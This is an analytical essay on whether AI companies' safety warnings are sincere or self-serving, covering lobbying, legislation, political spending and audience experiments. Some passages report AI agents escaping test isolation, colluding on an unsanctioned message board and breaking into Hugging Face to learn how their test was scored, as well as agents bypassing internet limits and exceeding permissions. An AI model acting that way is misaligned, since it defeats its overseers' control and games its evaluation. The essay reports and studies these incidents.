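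The case ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on that accusation. A nine-person advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, dismissing his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. By late July, xAI had brought an appeal in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

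### GPT-2: a warning that proved too strong

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full one, saying people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, both worked at OpenAI at the time.

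OpenAI had no product on sale, so it gave up no income by withholding the model, but it did need investors. It announced its for-profit arm a month later, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The headlines about a model too dangerous to release may have helped attract investment, though nobody has shown that they did.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages over the next nine months while outsiders tested them. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (November 2019) reported that people surveyed by Cornell University researchers gave the full version's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already trained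 and released their own copy in August, so withholding the original no longer stopped determined people from getting a similar model.

The outside tests suggest that GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI feared but was much less dangerous than the publicity implied. OpenAI may have made an honest mistake about a new technology. It also published the evidence that made its warning look excessive, which a company interested only in frightening people had no reason to do.

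### Claude Mythos Preview: a danger that outsiders confirmed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release generally. The company gave selected organisations access so they could look for flaws in their own software, which also let Anthropic decide who would be protected first.

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion, and by May it was seeking tens of billions more and aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. If any warning helped to sell a company, this one should have, because the same ability was both dangerous and useful.

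Altman called this release "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon restricted access to a cybersecurity tool of its own, so the same criticism would apply to his company. But a rival might copy a restricted release either because the danger is real or because restricting access helps sales, so OpenAI's decision doesn't show whether Altman was right.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided better evidence. It tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step cyberattack, and the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time to finish 30 per cent of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30).

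With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A real network may also be harder to attack than a simulation, especially if its owners notice the intruder and respond. Still, the test confirmed, independently of Anthropic, that the model could carry out a long attack.

This result makes the warning about Mythos Preview much more credible than the one about GPT-2, but it doesn't settle Anthropic's motive. A restricted release gives up income from everyone who can't buy the model, though that loss is small if the model is expensive to run and the company lacks the computing power to serve more customers.

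### Anthropic's calls for a slower pace

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion and noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Amodei repeated the call in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic has since filed its prospectus publicly.

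Much of the case against Anthropic relies on the timing of its warnings. The New Republic emphasizes that the company's $30 billion funding round came 17 days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January. It calls the essay a "pitch deck" because an investor can read the claim that AI is the most consequential technology in history as a reason to buy.

But a company that is nearly always raising money will issue nearly all its warnings close to a fundraising date. If it has four major financial events a year, evenly spaced, a warning published on a random day has a 33 per cent chance of falling in the 30 days before one of them (4 × 30 ÷ 365), and a 66 per cent chance of falling within 30 days on either side. In 2026 Anthropic had a funding round in February, reported talks about another in May, a confidential filing in June and a draft prospectus in September. The dates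 would be stronger evidence of a profit motive if Anthropic stopped issuing warnings between these events.

The terms of the June proposal matter more than its date. Anthropic wanted a slowdown only if its competitors around the world agreed and someone could enforce it. A company that only wanted attention could safely make this offer, because those conditions were unlikely to be met soon. An honest company that feared losing its lead to reckless rivals would make the same offer, so the proposal is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere.

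The New Republic also argues that Amodei's remedies are too modest for a man who believes AI might destabilise civilisation within a year or two. He has called for transparency laws, research into how models work, coordination within the industry and progressive taxation. Yet the same article says no company could stop even if it wanted to, because its employees would leave for competitors and its investors would sue. If that is true, we would expect modest proposals from a sincere executive too.

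### The Hugging Face break-in

Outsiders investigated an incident in July 2026 that gave the companies a reason to want a slower pace, though nobody can yet check whether slowing down would prevent a catastrophe.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, could hack when some of them left the test and broke into Hugging Face. In a brief independent investigation published in August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

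METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This resembles Wiener's worry about machines that play for points. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but knowing how the test was scored could help them improve their score.

This incident is good evidence that some of the dangers are real, partly because the warning didn't come from the company selling the AI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. The incident also made OpenAI's agents look unreliable, so it is hard to see it as an advertisement.

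The incident was still far from a machine takeover. It happened during a hacking test, people found out within days, and the agents seem to have been pursuing a better score rather than power. It supports warnings that developers can lose control of their agents, but gives much less support to warnings that this would end in human extinction.

### Companies that name concentrated power as a danger

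Some company texts warn about the concentration of wealth and power. Two of the five kinds of risk in *The Adolescence of Technology* are authoritarian governments using AI for political control and an extreme concentration of wealth. OpenAI's April 2026 industrial policy paper also named the concentration of wealth and power as a danger.

Companies that predict a concentration of wealth risk higher taxes and antitrust suits, but they are also telling investors where the wealth will go. Their warnings are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the risks alone would suggest, though they make it harder for the companies to deny the problem later.

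Most large companies never mention the risk that AI will concentrate wealth and power. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines what 200 of the world's largest listed companies say in public about the risks of AI. The sample consisted of the 100 largest by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers gathered 539 annual reports and other documents, used a language model to compare passages with a list of 24 risks, and had people check every classification. They used an earlier survey of 272 experts to see whether companies were acknowledging the gravest risks.

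| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it | Among the five that experts judged most severe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Yes |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | No |
| AI misalignment | 2% | No |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0% | Yes |

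About a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Across all the risks listed, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it (rank correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). They think the pattern fits earlier research in which companies reported risks to their own finances and neglected risks to the public.

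The results weaken the idea that fear is generally good for business. Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, which makes a product look worse, and only two acknowledged misalignment. If talk of uncontrollable AI reliably raised a company's value, more of them would probably have tried it.

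But companies do not normally advertise in annual reports. Alphabet and Meta also have large older businesses to protect, while a developer that sells only AI may gain more from dramatic claims about it. The study could not test this because its sample did not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares. Its documents were also collected in early 2026, before the year's worst incidents.

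### Warnings that cost something

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a costly signal. He left before his equity vested, NDTV reported in September 2026. He had been there for only about four months, so he lost shares he would have earned by staying rather than shares he already owned. Still, the company was worth close to a trillion dollars and was about to go public.

A profit motive is a poor explanation of Coxon's resignation. He gained an enormous audience, and fame can lead to paid work, but someone who wanted money could have waited for the shares, sold them and then resigned with the same warning. Coxon also risked more than an employee who signs an open letter and keeps his job. None of this shows what motivated the executives he accused.

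It is easier to find a commercial reason for the pauses at OpenAI. On 18 August 2026 the company said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. By then its agents had broken into another company, and it had good reason to fear lawsuits and new laws. The pause was also short enough for OpenAI to begin releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

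OpenAI gave up more with the pause it announced later in September. The pause covered all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with software tools, and had no set end date. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed limits on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A company that cared only about profit might well stop training agents that probed government websites, since the government is both a customer and a regulator.

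OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Shelving it meant giving up sales of a finished or nearly finished product. But customers want models they can control, so a careful seller might have held this one back for purely commercial reasons.

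Anthropic had similar reasons for its first pause. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. At the end of August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Fear of another break-in, and of having to describe it to investors, could explain the pause just as well as concern for the public.

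The delay Amodei announced in November is harder to explain that way. Anthropic could lose its place at the frontier by putting off its next model if rivals kept going. Outsiders can't check the original schedule, though, and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, so the sacrifice may be small. Sacks's argument about liability is still somewhat plausible here, but a company worried mainly about lawsuits would have more to gain from restricting the models its customers were already using.

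## What AI companies lobby for and pay for in politics

If AI companies warn of danger in order to capture their regulators, we would expect them to press for strict rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. From 2022 to 2025, most of the large companies instead worked to weaken or delay binding rules. Anthropic is the main exception, and OpenAI began asking for mandatory national rules in 2026.

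### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI used for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring and policing. In 2022 European legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Under that approach, customers would bear most of the duties. TIME magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in June 2023.

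By then Altman had asked the US Senate to require licenses for the most capable models. About a week after that testimony, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

The final EU AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers must normally also test a model for serious risks and report incidents if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such a broad law burdens small developers as well as large ones, so a company that wanted to shut out small rivals might have welcomed a stricter version. OpenAI instead tried to reduce its own obligations, which suggests that it saw the law mainly as a burden.

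### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models that another company had spent more than $10 million modifying. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

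Few start-ups could have reached either spending limit. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that start-ups would suffer anyway, because companies such as Meta might stop releasing the open-weight models that start-ups build on.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would have had to comply.

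In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken the bill by removing most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred, and relying instead on developers' liability for catastrophes they caused. After Wiener accepted many of its changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this.

Anthropic's position in 2024 doesn't fit the capture theory well. By the Townhall columnist's reasoning, a large company that wanted to burden small rivals should have preferred compulsory paperwork to liability, but Anthropic asked for liability over compulsory paperwork. Amodei's silence about liability in 2026 may show a change of mind, but it isn't part of a consistent strategy.

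Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it would apply strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether developers used their systems in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### The state laws that passed

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a milder bill that dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. It requires developers to disclose their safety practices but gives them much more freedom to choose those practices. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties.

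| Law | Who must comply | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Most developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it and report serious incidents |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly audit |
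| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025, later amended) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Frontier developers | Similar disclosures, with independent verification |
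| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | AI auditors | Register with the state and stay independent of the companies they audit |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI's position was less clear. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom urging him to avoid state requirements that duplicated federal safety frameworks. It wanted California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. The federal agreements were voluntary at the time. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported.

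New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, complained in June 2025 that the bill's fines could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored it, disagreed because the bill applied only to companies training very expensive models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support and asked for a federal law.

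Illinois went further by adding audits in SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the bill for "requiring independent verification of key disclosures". Audits are the part of these laws most likely to burden a company just above the threshold, because much of their cost is fixed, but a start-up with no frontier model would not need one.

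### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

Sacks posted his fear-mongering accusation on X in October 2025, after Clark published an essay admitting that he was afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had no reason to damage start-ups, because they were among its most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard but had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress had nothing to replace them with. The Senate had rejected that ban 99 to 1.

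Amodei has the stronger argument about start-ups. Sacks's claim about the origin of the state laws also fits poorly with the history of SB 1047, because Wiener was writing strict rules before Anthropic was willing to support them.

Sacks's accusation fits Anthropic's positions on open-weight models and foreign competitors better. Amodei told senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path", as Eric Miller noted in the Washington Examiner. Jon Decker of the advocacy group American Commitment objects that Anthropic wants to stop Americans from using Chinese AI products (*How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*, Washington Examiner, 2026). A ban would probably send some of those products' customers to Anthropic, whatever it did for national security.

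Anthropic had also spent months lobbying for limits on exports of Nvidia's chips. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic's own Fable model from spreading, because of cybersecurity concerns. Decker reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came under similar controls soon afterwards. He quotes a Trump administration official telling Politico that a company can't say its product might destroy the world "and then not expect the government to be involved". If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulator, it had failed badly by that summer.

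### OpenAI asks for binding rules

In April 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. She warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill would have no effect if Congress passed an overlapping law.

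On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to require common tests, independent assessments and incident reports before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups and small developers, and he warned against using safety rules to restrict open-weight models. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* compared the proposal to rules the EU had just agreed to scale back, so OpenAI was asking Congress for something close to what it had resisted in Europe.

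Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months earlier, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. OpenAI may therefore also have preferred moderate rules now to harsher ones after another incident.

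How much OpenAI's proposal would restrain the company depends on details that its earlier blueprint, from June, left open. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the blueprint never defined "severe risk", although its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term. Regulators would develop some of the tests later, together with the companies they were testing. Those companies would therefore help to decide what counts as passing, which is a more plausible route to regulatory capture than driving out start-ups with paperwork.

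A national law could also reduce regulation overall by overriding state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act would set federal rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, but would restrict state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. In July Lehane called the work a "productive step forward" and said states should not conduct highly technical reviews of models. By September he was writing that a common standard did not mean freezing the requirements in place, which is compatible with his July statement but leaves the states much more to do.

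OpenAI also endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them, too late to affect the legislature's votes. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reported.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, however, a company sued over harm can cite an audit under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive evidence that it behaved well. Small developers may not be able to pay for an audit that large ones can easily afford, so even voluntary audits could give large firms a modest advantage.

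### The White House accord

Lehane had written that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories promised internal controls, board oversight and external audits, but no court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

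Signing the accord didn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from seeking a stronger law, and refusing the president might have hurt them. But the accord gives legislators who dislike regulation a reason to say the companies are already dealing with the problem. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasted the companies' endorsement of self-regulation with the dozens of AI and privacy bills that California's legislature had just passed.

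### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government must report what they spend. The disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic show rapid growth from almost nothing:

| Federal lobbying, in millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.4 | 1.8 | about 3 | 3.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | about 3 | 5.64 |

The 2026 column is the sum of first-half figures, which Fakti.bg took from the Financial Times, and third-quarter figures from Infobae. From July to September, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million. Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its total is not strictly comparable with the other two.

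Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. But the gap has narrowed since the third quarter of 2023, when Meta spent $5.1 million and Anthropic, which had registered to lobby only that year, spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

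We can't tell from these totals what the companies wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company can list a bill in its disclosure without saying whether it supports or opposes it, and that spending money doesn't prove influence. Anthropic listed export controls and a bill to make data-centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI listed copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. This protection could help developers warn each other about dangerous models, but also coordinate against customers and smaller rivals.

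Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute and a former Federal Trade Commission adviser, said the lobbying was as much about "deterring regulation" as about winning an industrial policy that supports the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). On her account, companies want the government to buy and build generously but regulate lightly. This is still self-interested lobbying, but not the kind Sacks described.

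### The rival political committees

Two networks of political committees spent most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections. Both are built around super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, supports light AI regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors.

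The rival network, Public First, supports stricter safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on election filings, that Amodei gave it $1 million. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network's super PACs. In April, Anthropic was the nonprofit's only disclosed donor, and the nonprofit did not legally have to name the others, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. A restricted gift can still help a campaign by paying for the nonprofit's other work, which frees unrestricted money for elections.

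Both networks spent most heavily on Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future had named him its first target in November 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It objected that his RAISE Act was part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American progress. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation.

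OpenAI counts the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, yet its president, Greg Brockman, used his own money to help pay for the campaign against the law's author. OpenAI's employees were not much reassured that the money was his rather than the company's, and after they protested he backed out of giving another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

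The two networks reported these results after the November elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position on AI rules | Lighter, and national only | Stricter |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Notable result | Bores lost his primary | Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress |

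An independent tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals may be higher because they include other spending, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor.

Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the group spent widely on candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In Leading the Future's largest general-election contest, linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, and she lost.

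Candidates the group backs may not support its positions even if they win. Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Safety groups and donors with shares in AI companies

Critics make a similar complaint about AI safety groups' donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety research and advocacy. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds similar work. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021.

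Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared these fellows would steer legislators' attention towards extinction risks and licensing rules that suited the leading developers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

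These are real conflicts of interest. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which should keep him from profiting personally, but his philanthropy could have more money to give away if Anthropic grows.

A better reply is that the groups often asked for more than the companies wanted. The Center for AI Safety had received Open Philanthropy money, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic got it weakened. Tallinn signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have applied to Anthropic, though it might have helped the company catch up with OpenAI.

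The Center for AI Safety had a more direct conflict of interest. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, held a stake in Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI safety services and might have gained customers from compulsory audits. He gave up the stake in 2024 after critics of SB 1047 drew attention to it. A donor's or director's shares are a good reason to read a group's proposals closely, but SB 1047's effect on small firms depended on its $100 million threshold, regardless of who paid for the campaign.

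### More regulation or less, and who decides

Until 2026, most of the industry's political money and lobbying favored less regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the strictest California bill, and OpenAI also lobbied to make Europe's AI law less strict. Meta set up two super PACs to support AI-friendly candidates. Anthropic wanted more regulation than its rivals, but preferred disclosure and threshold-based rules to the stricter first version of SB 1047. Even after OpenAI changed its position, Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans were still among the largest funders of a network that seeks to override state laws.

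The usual story of regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation against small rivals, therefore doesn't describe the industry as a whole well. Companies with that aim would probably not have spent so much trying to stop regulation, and the laws that Anthropic supported spare most small firms. The story may still be partly true of limits on open-weight models and Chinese products, and of tests that the largest developers help to write.

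The spending is better evidence that AI is giving a few people political power. By the networks' own figures, the side asking for more regulation spent more, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, said that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation (quoted in Infobae). Among the donors it disclosed, the side asking for more regulation depended heavily on one AI company, Anthropic. If Anthropic decided that strict rules no longer suited it, candidates who wanted them would lose their largest known source of help against Leading the Future.

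Anthropic can also afford this influence easily. It spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 0.02 per cent of its revenue for the period. Its $20 million gift to Public First Action was more than three times what it spent on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Wealthy individuals can spend much more. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Musk spent over $445 million, according to NDTV Profit. Much of that money went to general partisan causes rather than AI policy.

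Voters limited what the spending could achieve in November. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. But a dollar spent on preventing AI regulation may have more effect than a dollar spent on passing it, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Donors who oppose a bill have to persuade only 41 senators, while its supporters need 60, a majority in the House and usually the president's signature.

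## Experiments on what warnings about AI do to an audience

Researchers have tested much more directly whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms than whether warnings help to sell AI.

### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed news headlines to people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

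Each experiment had four main groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts on one topic, which was existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for all three topics.

Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. Depending on the study, participants rated how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

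The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value in brackets is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5) would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines did nothing.

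| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
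| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was small, about 6 or 7 per cent of the range of the five-point scale, and on the ten-point scale it was no longer statistically significant after the correction. Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose slightly or didn't change. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

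The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments. People who had just read about extinction rated the impact of present harms lower, perhaps because losing a job looks minor next to the end of humanity. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, but the result is still some evidence.

The result looks weaker because the larger Study 3 did not replicate it. Calculated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the 95 per cent confidence interval in Study 3 runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. But Study 3 had no British participants, and people rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas each person in Study 2 rated one picked at random. A small fall, or one that occurs mainly in Britain, is still possible.

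The impact scale may also be a crude measure. In Study 3, people rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate ones. That is strange if they were really comparing human extinction with biased software, and it suggests that many people gave a high number to anything that sounded bad.

Hoes seems to have had little sympathy for warnings about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes a post in which she called them "sci-fi doom", and argues that any bias she had would have run against her own finding. That is fair for the finding about distraction, but the other main result, that people worry more about present harms than about extinction, would have fit her views.

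Her later summary was more careful than the article's title. She told the University of Zurich, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The three experiments support that claim, but they don't show that distraction never happens.

### Which warnings make people want to act

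People in the Zurich experiments could give every risk a high score, but a message test from October 2025 made its participants choose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

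Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth of the six topics among people aged 18 to 24.

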